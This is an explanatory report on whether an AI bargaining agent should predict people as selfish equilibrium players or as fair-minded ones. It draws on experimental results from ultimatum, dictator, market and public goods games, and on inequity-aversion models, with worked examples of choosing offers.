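# Should AI agents model people as fair-minded or as rational equilibrium players?

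## The question and the games used to study it

An AI agent that bargains or works with a person has to predict what that person will do. Economics and psychology offer two main ways to do this. One treats people as rational equilibrium players, who care only about their own gain, reason without error and expect everyone else to do the same. The other treats people as fair-minded, meaning they also care about equality, kindness, promises or what others expect of them. Economists call these concerns social preferences.

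Fehr and Schmidt (2005), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, trace the choice between these two models of people to the early days of experimental economics. In the 1950s Vernon Smith discovered that laboratory markets for identical goods quickly settle at the outcome theory predicts for self-interested traders. Hundreds of later experiments produced the same result, and economists read them as support for the assumption that people are selfish. Their confidence weakened in the 1980s, when researchers began to study bargaining between two people.

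In this report, an agent's counterpart is the person it negotiates with or works with on a joint task. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. Its counterpart model is its prediction of how the counterpart will respond to each action the agent might take.

### How a prediction picks an offer

Suppose an AI agent is buying a second-hand bicycle for someone who would pay up to $110, and the seller would accept $100. Any price in between leaves both people better off and determines how they split the $10 gain. The agent can make one final offer. If it expects the seller to care only about money, it should offer $100.05, because the seller would rather gain five cents than nothing. If it expects many sellers to walk away from that price, it should offer more.

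Let x be the part of the $10 that the agent offers to the seller, and P(x) the probability, according to its counterpart model, that the seller accepts. Let F be the agent's fallback payoff, which is what the principal gets if the deal fails (the gain from the next-best bicycle, say). The expected value of an offer is then

V(x) = P(x) × (10 − x) + (1 − P(x)) × F

and the agent should choose the x that makes V(x) largest. That offer is its best response to its counterpart model. It is only as good as the model, since P(x) is a prediction and the real seller may behave differently.

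One way to build P(x) is to give each person an acceptance threshold, the smallest share they will take rather than leave both sides with nothing. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), a study of mixed populations of people and machines, a responder with threshold q accepts any offer p of at least q. For an agent that does not know its counterpart's threshold, P(x) is the proportion of people whose threshold is x or lower.

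Without the bicycle, this is the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share, and otherwise both get nothing. David Levine's *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* reproduces results from the tenth round of an experiment by Roth and colleagues, in which American players divided $10. Responders refused 66% of offers of $3 or less, 27% of offers between $4 and $4.75, and no offers of $5. The table below applies the rule to those figures, treating every offer of $3 or less as $3 and every offer between $4 and $4.75 as $4.

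| Offer | Proposer keeps | Accepted | Expected value, no fallback | Expected value, $3 fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $7 | 34% | $2.38 | $4.36 |
| $4 | $6 | 73% | $4.38 | $5.19 |
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |

With no fallback, an even split earns the proposer the most. The figures come from only 27 offers, three of them in the lowest band, so they illustrate the method but do not give a reliable acceptance curve. Still, human proposers seem to make a similar calculation. Fehr and Schmidt cite Roth and colleagues' finding that the most common offer in the ultimatum game tends to maximise the proposer's expected income.

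A fallback worth more than about $2.30 makes $4 the better offer. Raising an offer by a cent costs the principal a cent in every deal that goes through, but it slightly increases the chance of a deal, P(x), and a deal is worth 10 − x − F more than no deal. If P(x) rises smoothly, the two effects balance at the best offer, where P′(x) × (10 − x − F) = P(x). A better fallback reduces the gain from a deal and so favours a lower offer.

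The last column of the table assumes that responders would behave the same way if refusal hurt the proposer less, but they might not. Suleiman (1996), as summarised by Fehr and Schmidt, ran games in which refusal destroyed only a fraction of the money and each side kept its proposed share of the rest. Proposers offered more when refusal destroyed a larger fraction.

### Payoff, utility and equilibrium

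A payoff is the money or points a player receives. Utility is everything the player cares about, which may include other people's payoffs. A responder who refuses $1 out of $10 gives up a payoff of $1, but may prefer that to letting the proposer keep $9. Experimenters can set payoffs, but players bring their own utilities. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, therefore separates a "game protocol", which consists of the rules and the material rewards, from the game itself, which also includes the players' preferences.

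A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, detailed enough for another person or a program to follow. In the $10 ultimatum game, the proposer's strategy is one number, the amount to offer. The responder's strategy is longer because it specifies a response to every possible offer.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain utility by changing strategy alone. This condition rules out very little in the ultimatum game. If a selfish responder plans to refuse anything below $6, a selfish proposer can do no better than offer $6. The responder loses nothing by holding to this plan, because the proposer never offers less. By the same reasoning, an offer of $2, $5 or $8 can be part of a Nash equilibrium.

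This equilibrium depends on the responder's threat to reject an offer of $2, but a selfish responder who actually received that offer would accept it. In 1965 Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes such threats. A subgame is, roughly, the rest of a game from a point where the player to move knows everything that has happened so far. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach.

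Backward induction is the usual way to find an equilibrium when players move in turn. It starts at the last decision and works towards the first. If offers in the $10 game move in steps of five cents, a selfish responder gains from accepting any offer of five cents or more. A selfish proposer who foresees this offers five cents and keeps $9.95. (A selfish responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of zero.) The selfish equilibrium prediction is the play that follows when everyone cares only about their own payoff, reasons in this way and expects the same of others.

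Backward induction also assumes that each player knows what the others want, and a little doubt about this can overturn its prediction. An agent that deals with strangers always has some doubt about what they want. Levine shows the effect with a game about entering a market. If the newcomer stays out, both sides get 0. If the newcomer enters, the incumbent can fight, which gives each side -2, or give way, which gives the newcomer 1 and the incumbent -1. The incumbent loses less by giving way, so backward induction predicts entry. Levine then adds a 1% chance, which only the newcomer can check, that a fight would give the newcomer 1 and the incumbent 0. This creates a new equilibrium in which the newcomer enters only in the rare case. When the incumbent sees an entry, it infers that the rare case has occurred and fights. In the other 99% of cases, the newcomer expects a fight and stays out,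 the opposite of what backward induction predicted.

### The other standard games

Researchers use a few related games besides the ultimatum game. They usually pair strangers anonymously, often for a single play, so nobody can profit from building a reputation.

In the dictator game, the proposer divides the money and the other player has no say, so the proposer doesn't have to worry about a refusal.

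In the trust game, an investor and a trustee each start with a sum S. The investor sends the trustee some amount y, which the experimenter triples. The trustee then sends back any amount z. The investor ends with S − y + z and the trustee with S + 3y − z. For example, if each starts with $10, the investor sends $5, and the trustee returns $7, then the investor ends with $12 and the trustee with $18.

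The gift-exchange game is a simplified employment contract. An employer offers a wage w, which a worker accepts or refuses. If the worker refuses, both get nothing. A worker who accepts then chooses an effort level e, and more effort costs the worker more and earns the employer more. The second mover can therefore enlarge the total, a role that belongs to the first mover in the trust game. Fehr and Schmidt point out that the payoff formula matters. Some experiments pay the employer (v − w) × e, where v is the value of full effort, and others pay v × e − w. With v at 100, a wage of 60 and an effort of 0.1, the employer earns 4 under the first formula and loses 50 under the second. Both versions are called the gift-exchange game, so an agent that learned from one could badly misjudge the risk of generosity in the other.

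In a public goods game, each member of a group receives the same endowment and decides, at the same time as the others, how much to put into a common pot. Every dollar in the pot pays a fixed amount to each member, whoever contributed it. That amount is less than a dollar, but the payments to the whole group add up to more than a dollar. Suppose four people hold $10 each and every dollar in the pot pays each of them $0.40. If all contribute everything, each ends with $16. If nobody contributes, each keeps $10. A member who contributes one more dollar gets only $0.40 back, whatever the others do.

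Alternating-offer bargaining comes closest to an ordinary negotiation. One player proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer. Each refusal shrinks the sum to represent losses caused by delay, so $10 in the first round might become $8 in the second. Play continues until someone accepts. Some versions have a fixed number of rounds, and a refusal in the last round leaves both players with nothing. The one-round version is the ultimatum game.

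### Selfishness and rationality are separate assumptions

The common claim that someone who turns down free money is irrational confuses two assumptions. Selfishness is an assumption about preferences, or what people want, while equilibrium is an assumption about reasoning, or how well they pursue what they want and how accurately they foresee what others will do. Levine writes that selfishness "is not part of any theory of 'rational' play".

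There is evidence that people can be unselfish and still choose consistently. *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics* (Samuelson, 2004) describes dictator games in which Andreoni and Miller varied how much the recipient gained for each dollar the dictator gave up. Some dictators cared about more than their own money, yet most chose as if they had stable preferences and made consistent trade-offs between their aims.

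Either assumption can hold or fail without the other, which gives four combinations.

Selfish players in equilibrium are the textbook case, in which the proposer offers five cents and the responder takes it.

Fair-minded players can be in equilibrium too. Weibull uses a simplified ultimatum game in which the proposer chooses between an even split, which takes effect at once, and a 90/10 split, which the responder may refuse. Suppose the responder would rather both got nothing than accept 10%, and the proposer knows it. Backward induction works as before. The responder would refuse 90/10, so the proposer chooses the even split. This is the unique subgame-perfect outcome, and neither player makes a mistake. The proposer doesn't have to be fair-minded as long as they know the responder's preferences. Since each player can rank the three possible outcomes in six ways, these rules are compatible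 with 36 different games.

Selfish players can also fail to play the equilibrium. A selfish bargainer in an alternating-offer game may choose an opening demand without considering what happens after a refusal. In work that Weibull cites, Johnson and colleagues used software to track what players attended to and found that many ignored later stages when making early decisions.

The remaining combination is a fair-minded player who reasons poorly. In the public goods game above, this could be someone who wants everyone to end up equal but contributes all $10 without considering what the others will do. If the other three contribute nothing, this person finishes with $4 and each of the others with $14. The contributor dislikes this outcome because it is unfair as well as because they lost money, and would have avoided it by predicting the others' choices better.

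Behaviour alone often fails to show which combination produced it. Weibull breaks the selfish equilibrium prediction for the two-option game into five hypotheses. The hypotheses are that the responder (1) prefers a small share to nothing and (2) acts on that preference, and that the proposer (3) knows both of these things, (4) prefers the larger share to an even split, and (5) acts on that knowledge and preference. An offer of an even split shows that at least one of the five is false, but not which, because a generous proposer and a greedy one who expects a low offer to be refused would both make it.

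Andreoni and Blanchard (2006), in *Testing subgame perfection apart from fairness in ultimatum games*, tried to separate the effects of fairness and imperfect learning. They compared ordinary ultimatum games with a tournament version designed to keep fairness from influencing behaviour. After ten rounds, they attributed about half of the demands that departed from subgame perfection to fairness and the rest to imperfect learning. An AI agent can therefore mispredict people by misjudging what they want or by overestimating how well they reason, and correcting one error will not correct the other.

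### Predicting, wanting and using

An agent's model of other people is also separate from its own aims. A passing game run by McKelvey and Palfrey in 1992 and analysed by Levine shows why an agent with a purely selfish principal may still need a model of generous people. Two players take turns to grab a pot of money or pass it. The pot starts at $0.50 and doubles with each pass, and whoever grabs it gets 80% while the other player gets 20%. If both players are selfish, backward induction implies that the first should grab at once. But of the players who reached the fourth and last move, 18% passed, giving up $1.60 so that the other would receive $5.60 more. A selfish player one move earlier would get $1.60 by grabbing. Passing would yield $6.40 with a probability of 18% and $0.80 otherwise, an average of slightly over $1.80, so even this small share of generous players makes passing the better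 move.

Camerer and Fehr argue in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that a minority of people who care about others can lead a whole group to cooperate, and a minority of selfish people can lead it not to, depending on the incentives each minority creates for everyone else. An agent therefore needs some idea of the mix of types and of how the rules shape that mix's effect on the group, not just which type is most common.

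What the agent should predict is an empirical question. *A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games* describes one way to answer it. Researchers submitted programs that predicted behaviour from a game's incentives, and the organisers ranked the programs by prediction error. People's behaviour may also depend on whether they think they are dealing with a human or an AI. In one condition of *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human proposers offered about 3.3 points to opponents labelled human and about 2.4 to those labelled AI.

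The agent's principal should decide what the agent aims for, within any limits set by law and the agent's developer. One buyer may want the lowest price, and another may want a price that the seller will think fair. In the formula for V(x), these aims change the value of each outcome but not P(x), because a buyer's wish to be fair does not change how likely a given seller is to accept $3.

The formula does not specify how the agent may use its prediction. Suppose the agent learns that a particular seller hates to disappoint people and will accept a poor price after a friendly conversation. With a more accurate P(x), the agent can better estimate how much it could gain from that. An experiment could also measure how many sellers would refuse the price if they understood how the agent had arrived at it. But acceptance rates cannot establish whether the agent may go ahead, because that depends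 on what people owe one another in a bargain.

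## Selfish equilibrium play as a prediction of people

An agent can immediately predict how a stranger will play if it assumes selfish equilibrium play, because the calculation requires only the rules of the game and the payoffs. There are two other arguments for modeling people this way. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play protects the agent even if it predicts the other player wrongly. And people who depart from selfish equilibrium play usually lose money, so they should learn to stop with practice and large sums at stake.

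### The zero-sum guarantee

A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins, the other loses. In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. One player wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. An agent that chooses heads or tails with equal probability breaks even on average whatever its opponent does. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average payoff against any opponent. These are also the equilibrium strategies.

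The guarantee follows from the definition of equilibrium. The opponent's equilibrium strategy is already a best response to the agent's, so the opponent cannot gain by switching to another. Since any loss for the agent would be a gain for the opponent, the switch cannot hurt the agent either. The guarantee therefore holds whether the opponent is rational, selfish or confused. The drawback is that an agent that sticks to equilibrium play wins nothing extra from someone who always chooses heads.

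Dividing $10 is a zero-sum game only if the two people are certain to agree. If a responder refuses five cents, the responder loses five cents and the proposer loses $9.95. A responder could in principle refuse even $9, so no offer, including the equilibrium one, guarantees the proposer more than the fallback payoff of zero. An agent therefore can't choose between offers by comparing what they guarantee, and has to estimate P(x), the chance of acceptance. If responders always accept an even split, an offer of five cents must be accepted just over half the time to earn as much on average.

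### A three-stage game worked backwards

Alternating-offer bargaining requires more equilibrium reasoning, because the prediction depends on who moves last and how much each side loses from delay. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used a version designed for *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining* (Ochs and Roth, 1989). Two players divide 100 points. Player 1 proposes in stages 1 and 3, and player 2 proposes in stage 2. If player 2 refuses the offer in stage 3, both get nothing. Each stage of delay multiplies the value of player 1's points by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4. These multipliers are the players' discount factors, and player 1 is more patient because their factor is higher.

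Backward induction starts in stage 3. A selfish player 2 would accept anything there, so player 1 would keep all 100 points. After two delays, those points are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 to player 1.

In stage 2, player 2 must therefore offer something worth at least 36 to player 1. Points agreed in stage 2 are worth 0.6 each to player 1, so the offer has to be 36 ÷ 0.6 = 60 points. Player 2 keeps 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 after one delay.

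In stage 1, player 1 can foresee that a refusal would leave player 2 with 16. An opening offer of 16 is enough, and player 1 keeps 84. (The derivation assumes that a player who is indifferent accepts.)

Small changes to the rules change this prediction a lot. Without stage 3, player 2 makes the last offer and could keep all 100 points in stage 2. Those points would be worth 40 to player 2 after discounting, so the predicted opening offer rises to 40. If player 2 is also as patient as player 1, the predicted offer rises to 60.

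People's offers hardly follow the equilibrium prediction. Ochs and Roth found that an equilibrium which assumes bargainers care only about money had little predictive power. The first mover had an advantage whatever the equilibrium prediction. In their review of later experiments, Fu and colleagues report that the number of stages made no difference to behaviour and that discount factors had small and mixed effects. In their own human comparison group, 26 people in Osaka played 130 games with one another. The average opening offer was 41.7 points, and nobody offered as little as 16.

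The refusals are even harder to reconcile with selfishness. Suppose player 2 refuses 45 points and then proposes to keep 70, which would be worth only 28 in stage 2 even if player 1 agreed. No counteroffer could have left player 2 better off than accepting, because all 100 points would be worth only 40 by then. Of the 15 opening offers that people in the Osaka group refused, 11 led to a counteroffer that would have left the refuser worse off than accepting. Ochs and Roth found the same pattern in their own data and in earlier experiments they reanalysed. They concluded that the bargainers cared about more than money, although simple error could account for some refusals.

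Equilibrium reasoning can still help predict which way behavior will change. Fu and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which Weg and colleagues varied what players could get elsewhere if bargaining failed. Demands moved in the direction that subgame-perfect equilibrium predicted, but their levels differed systematically from the prediction. An agent could reasonably expect a counterpart with a better alternative to ask for more, without relying on the equilibrium to predict how much more.

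### Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) reports that the proposers offered 36.7% of the sum on average, and that one responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4.

Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries. The average offer was 40.4% of the sum, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Students of economics and business behaved much like everyone else. The selfish prediction was therefore wrong about both proposers and responders.

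The selfish model needs no data about the individual, but neither does a forecast based on how people in general behave. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) summarises the human evidence as an average share slightly above 40%, with an even split the most common offer. An agent that knows only this about a stranger can predict better than one that expects five cents out of $10.

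The pooled figures are a rough guide to P(x), though. Each of the 75 results is a group average, and the analysis doesn't include data on how much offers varied within a group. The refusal rate was also about 13 percentage points higher when responders stated in advance the lowest offer they would accept than when they answered an actual offer. An agent that learned acceptance thresholds from questionnaires might therefore expect too many refusals.

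### Differences between cultures

The selfish prediction is the same for every population, so any systematic difference between populations counts against it. In 1991 Roth and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. Offers were highest in the American and Yugoslav groups, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel. Henrich (2000), whose results Oosterbeek and colleagues include, found an average offer of only 26% among 21 Machiguenga people in the Peruvian Amazon. Henrich and colleagues later found large differences among 15 small-scale societies. Offers were higher where people relied more on market exchange in daily life, which is the opposite of what we would expect if markets taught selfishness.

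Responses to the same offer also vary between groups. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, reports that Kenyan farmers refused every offer of 10%, while American students refused slightly fewer than half of such offers.

This doesn't mean an agent should adjust its offer to a person's country. Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, but Buchan and colleagues later found the reverse. Most of these studies recruited people in one city per country, so a difference between Pittsburgh and Tokyo might be no larger than one between Pittsburgh and New York. When Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped the results by region, offers did not differ significantly, but refusals did. For offers of the same size, responders in Asia refused more often than those in the United States, and responders in the eastern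 United States refused more often than those in the west. National income, inequality and survey measures of trust explained neither offers nor refusals.

### Practice and large sums

Practice might bring people closer to the selfish prediction if their early choices were mistakes. Andreoni and Blanchard's tournament, described earlier, suggests that imperfect learning explains part of the gap. But what people learn depends on whom they meet. A proposer whose low offer is refused learns to offer more. In the four-city experiment, players showed no sign of approaching equilibrium as they gained experience over repeated games, and behaviour in the cities grew further apart with practice.

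Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016) explain in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* that stakes can matter only if people make errors or care about something besides money. The argument about large sums therefore needs an assumption that the selfish model lacks. A player who cares only about money and makes no mistakes accepts five cents out of $10 and $50 out of $10,000 alike. With more at stake, people may think harder or decide that punishing unfairness is too expensive. Greater fear of losing the deal can have the opposite effect by leading a proposer to offer a larger share.

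Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, studied practice and stakes together. They ran the experiment in Slovakia, where low wages let them offer sums that were large relative to local pay. Each person played ten games against different opponents, always in the same role and for the same amount.

| Sum to divide | Hours of average wages | Refused, all offers | Refused, offers below half |
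|---|---|---|---|
| 60 crowns | 2.5 | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| 300 crowns | 12.5 | 12.1% | 16.0% |
| 1,500 crowns | 62.5 | 8.8% | 13.6% |

Stakes had no significant effect in the first round. Over all ten rounds, responders rejected comparable offers less often when more money was at stake, and proposers playing for larger sums gradually lowered their offers. Slonim and Roth attribute that decline to learning, since responders rejected these proposers' offers less often. Even so, 92% of offers at the highest stakes gave the responder at least a quarter of the money.

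In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999), Cameron raised the stakes further in Indonesia, to three times the average participant's monthly spending. Responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, but proposers barely changed their offers.

Researchers learn little from these experiments about who would accept a low offer if few proposers make one. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) nudged proposers towards low offers and used much larger sums than earlier researchers had. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015) summarises the experiment, which took place in Indian villages with stakes that differed by a factor of 1,000. At the highest stakes, roughly a year's income, responders refused only one offer in 24. At the next level down, about a month's income, they refused more than a quarter.

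This is the best evidence that enough money makes responders behave as the selfish model predicts. But it comes from only 24 offers, so it is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 20%. The result for a month's income also suggests that the sums have to be very large. Most of what an AI agent is likely to haggle over for a person, such as a phone contract or a used bicycle, is worth much less.

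Offers do not come close to the equilibrium either, even at high stakes. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, the predicted share offered fell by less than six percentage points as stakes rose from their lowest, a tiny fraction of a country's average annual income, to their highest, more than a sixth of it.

### Markets in which the selfish prediction works

In Roth and colleagues' four-city experiment, the selfish model predicted play poorly in the ultimatum game but had one of its clearest successes in a market game. In the market game, several bidders make sealed bids for an object worth the same to all of them. The highest bidder earns the object's value minus the bid, and the others earn nothing.

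Suppose the object is worth $10 and the highest bid is $6. Any loser could have bid $6.05 and earned $3.95. The same reasoning applies at $7 and $9, so in equilibrium competition pushes the price to $10 or just below, and the seller gets nearly everything. In effect, the bidders are proposers competing to have the seller accept their division of the $10, and the predicted split is as lopsided as in the ultimatum game.

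This time, bids quickly converged on the equilibrium in all four cities, as the theory predicts. Slonim and Roth repeated the market game in Slovakia at each of their three stake levels. They thought large sums might encourage bidders to cooperate tacitly and keep prices down, but the price quickly reached equilibrium at every level and stayed there.

The double auction is the other great success. Many of the experiments that first persuaded economists that people are selfish used this type of market. Buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and anyone can accept an offer at any time. The experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit is worth and each seller what a unit costs. Suppose four buyers value one unit each at $10, $9, $8 and $6, and four sellers have costs of $3, $4, $5 and $7. At any price between $6 and $7, exactly three buyers want to buy and three sellers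 want to sell. The theory predicts three trades at about that price, and markets of this kind do settle close to such predictions. The predicted outcome is a competitive equilibrium, where supply matches demand, and traders can reach it just by taking better prices when they see them, without working through anyone else's reasoning.

Culture also makes less difference in markets. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite experiments by Kachelmeier and Shehata in the United States, Canada and China that found no cultural differences.

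### What makes the selfish prediction accurate

The most important condition is that no single person can change how the gains are divided. An ultimatum responder who dislikes a low offer can destroy the proposer's share by rejecting it, but a bidder who bids $5 for the $10 object because that seems fair will just lose to someone else. Fair-minded people may then act as selfish ones would, because acting on their sense of fairness wouldn't change the division. So an agent that buys a standard product from one of many competing sellers can use the selfish prediction with some confidence, even if every seller cares about fairness.

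Proposers are also more selfish when responders can't refuse. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe an experiment in which Forsythe and colleagues compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game. With $5 to divide, 65% of ultimatum proposers offered half or more, compared with 21% of dictators. Much of the generosity in ultimatum games therefore seems to be caution about refusals. But the selfish prediction was still wrong about most dictators, since only 36% gave nothing when dividing $5 and only 21% when dividing $10.

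People who feel they have earned a strong position take more advantage of it. Hoffman and colleagues assigned roles at random in some ultimatum games and by performance in a general knowledge quiz in others. Proposers who had earned their role in the quiz offered less than those assigned at random, whether the sum was $10 or $100.

What the responder knows can matter more than any of this, because people cannot easily object to an unequal division if they don't know the other share. In another study that Karagözoğlu and Urhan review, Straub and Murnighan asked 45 people for the smallest offer they would accept. Eleven would take one cent when they knew that the proposer was dividing $10, compared with 29 when they did not know the sum.

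This makes the bicycle sale from the start of the report less like an ultimatum game than it first appeared. The seller knows their own minimum is $100 but probably doesn't know the buyer would pay $110. An offer of $100.05 might look like an ordinary low bid rather than a demand for nearly all of the gain, so the selfish prediction could be closer to the truth than laboratory refusal rates suggest. But 16 of the 45 people wanted more than a cent even when the sum was hidden, and a real seller would have some idea of what other buyers pay for bicycles.

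## Inequity aversion

The selfish model predicts behavior poorly when two people bargain but well when many compete. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) looked for a single model to fit both situations. They kept the assumption that people reason correctly to an equilibrium and changed only the assumption about what people want. In their model, some people are selfish, while the rest dislike unequal payoffs and will give up money to make them more equal. Fehr and Schmidt call this preference inequity aversion.

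### The utility function

In a two-player game, a player's utility depends on who is ahead:

- When behind, utility = own payoff − α × (other's payoff − own payoff)
- When ahead, utility = own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff)

A player loses α units of utility for each dollar they are behind and β units for each dollar they are ahead. If the payoffs are equal, utility is just the player's own payoff. Each person has their own α and β, and a selfish person has zero for both.

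For someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, getting $3 while the other player gets $7 has a utility of 3 − 4 = −1, so they would rather both got nothing. Getting $7 while the other player gets $3 has a utility of 7 − 0.6 × 4 = 4.6, so they would rather both got $5, which has a utility of 5.

With more than two players, each player compares their payoff with everyone else's. In the formula, α multiplies the total amount by which others are ahead, and β multiplies the total amount by which others are behind, with each total divided by the number of other players. Players don't mind inequality among the others.

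Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because earlier research had found that people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β between 0 and 1. A player with a β of 0.5 who is ahead doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. With a β of 1, the player would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will pay a dollar to cut the other's payoff by (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $2 if α is 1 and $1.25 if α is 4.

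### The acceptance threshold and the best single offer

In the $10 ultimatum game, a responder who accepts an offer x of less than $5 ends up behind by 10 − 2x. Accepting therefore has a utility of x − α(10 − 2x). Refusing leaves both players with nothing and has a utility of zero. The responder accepts if

x ≥ α(10 − 2x), which rearranges to x ≥ 10 × α/(1 + 2α).

The acceptance threshold, as a share of the money, is α/(1 + 2α), which rises with α but never reaches one half. Everyone accepts $5 or more, because when β is below 1, giving up the larger share is always worse than being ahead.

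An agent choosing an offer for a stranger needs to know how α varies in the population. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a simple distribution that fits the results of ultimatum experiments. The table shows what the agent can expect from an offer at each threshold, assuming people accept offers that exactly meet their threshold. In the first row, the agent offers almost nothing.

| α | Proportion of people | Threshold, as a share of the money | Proportion who accept an offer at this threshold | Agent's expected share |
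|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | 100% | 0.56 |

An agent that aims only to maximise its principal's payoff should offer a third. Offering 4/9 would persuade the last 10% of responders to accept, but it would mean giving an extra ninth of the money to the 90% who would have accepted a third. A principal who dislikes being ahead might still prefer 4/9. By the same calculation, it is the best offer if the principal's β is between about 0.24 and 0.5, and an even split is best if β is higher.

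Offering slightly too little is expensive here. Everyone with an α of 1 rejects an offer of 30%, which earns 0.42 on average. Planning for the average person doesn't work either, because the average α of 0.85 implies a threshold of about 31%, and an offer at that level earns only 0.41. Real thresholds surely vary more smoothly, but the agent still has to know both the average α and how widely α varies.

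The agent could estimate P(x), the probability of acceptance, from a record of past refusals, without any theory of what people want. The theory helps when the rules change. Suppose the principal has a fallback worth $3 and the responder, who has none, knows this. Refusing now leaves the responder $3 behind, with a utility of −3α, instead of making the two equal. The threshold in dollars falls from 10α/(1 + 2α) to 7α/(1 + 2α). Someone with an α of 1 would accept as little as $2.33, down from $3.33, and $2.33 becomes the best single offer.

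The calculation assumes that responders know what the other side stands to gain, so it may not apply to the bicycle sale.

### Why competition produces selfish outcomes

The same preferences lead to very unequal outcomes in the market game, in which bidders compete for an object worth $10 to each. Suppose one of two bidders offers the seller $6. If the other lets this bid win, the seller gets $6, the winner earns $4 and the loser gets nothing. The loser is behind the other two by $10 in total, or $5 on average, so has a utility of −5α.

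If the second bidder offered $6.05 instead, they would earn $3.95, which is $2.10 less than the seller and $3.95 more than the rival. Their utility would be 3.95 − 1.05α − 1.975β. Since β is less than 1, this is better than −5α whatever the bidder's α and β. A bidder who stops out of fairness still gets a utility of −5α, however the other two divide the $10, so outbidding remains worthwhile as the price rises. The seller therefore ends up with all or nearly all of the money.

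Competition among responders has a similar effect. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere in which a proposer made one offer to five responders, and a random draw decided which of those who accepted got the money. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. A responder who expects another to accept cannot prevent the inequality by refusing. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness 2024), a review published in the Journal of Economic Literature in 2025, cites later experiments in which this expectation was a main reason responders accepted low offers.

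Fairness should still matter in a competitive market if one person can cancel the deal. Fehr and Schmidt suggest testing this with a market game in which the winning bidder may then withdraw, leaving everyone with nothing. A bidder who hated earning less than the seller might withdraw, though a selfish one never would. The seller could therefore do better by accepting an even split than a higher bid. They also expect fairness to matter more in labour markets than in most markets for goods, because a worker who feels underpaid can put in less effort. An agent that hires people by competitive bidding should not assume that the lowest bidder will work as hard as someone paid more.

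### Two rival models

Bolton and Ockenfels published a similar model in 2000, in which people care about their own payoff and their share of the total. They are most satisfied with their share when it equals the average, which is one third in a group of three. For two players, the model's predictions are usually much the same as those of Fehr and Schmidt's, but the models differ in larger groups. Suppose you get $5 while two other people get either $5 each or $10 and nothing. Your share is a third in both cases, so Bolton and Ockenfels predict that you won't care which happens. Fehr and Schmidt predict that you will mind being behind one person and ahead of the other.

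Fehr and Schmidt use this difference to argue for their model. In public goods games where members can pay to punish one another, contributors mostly punish non-contributors. A contributor who only wanted to get closer to the average payoff would gain just as much from punishing another contributor.

Neither model fits the dictator game well. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a dictator with a β below 0.5 gives nothing and one with a β above 0.5 gives half. But in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60% of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt say their model could account for this if each extra dollar of lead bothered people more than the last. Bolton and Ockenfels assume that a very small departure from equality doesn't bother people, so dictators in their model never give exactly half, but about 20% in the experiment did.

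Charness and Rabin (2002) took a different approach. In their model, people care about the total payoff and about whoever has least:

utility = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]

Here λ is how much the person cares about the group, and δ is how much of that concern goes to the worst-off member. Suppose both are 0.5 and the person can choose between 400 points each and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other player. The equal split has a utility of 500 and the unequal one 562.5, so this person gives up 25 points and ends up far behind the other player, which someone with a positive α would never do.

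The formula can't explain why people refuse positive offers in bargaining. It never counts anyone's payoff negatively, so a responder with these preferences would accept any positive offer. Charness and Rabin's full theory can account for refusals because it also allows for reactions to how others behave.

### Equality or total welfare

Charness and Rabin gave students a choice between 400 points for each player and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other player, and half chose the second option. In another version, students could let the other player have 750 without losing any points themselves, and 69% did so. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) tested about 380 economics and business students and similarly concluded that students cared about the total payoff and seemed to value equality only when it helped whoever had least.

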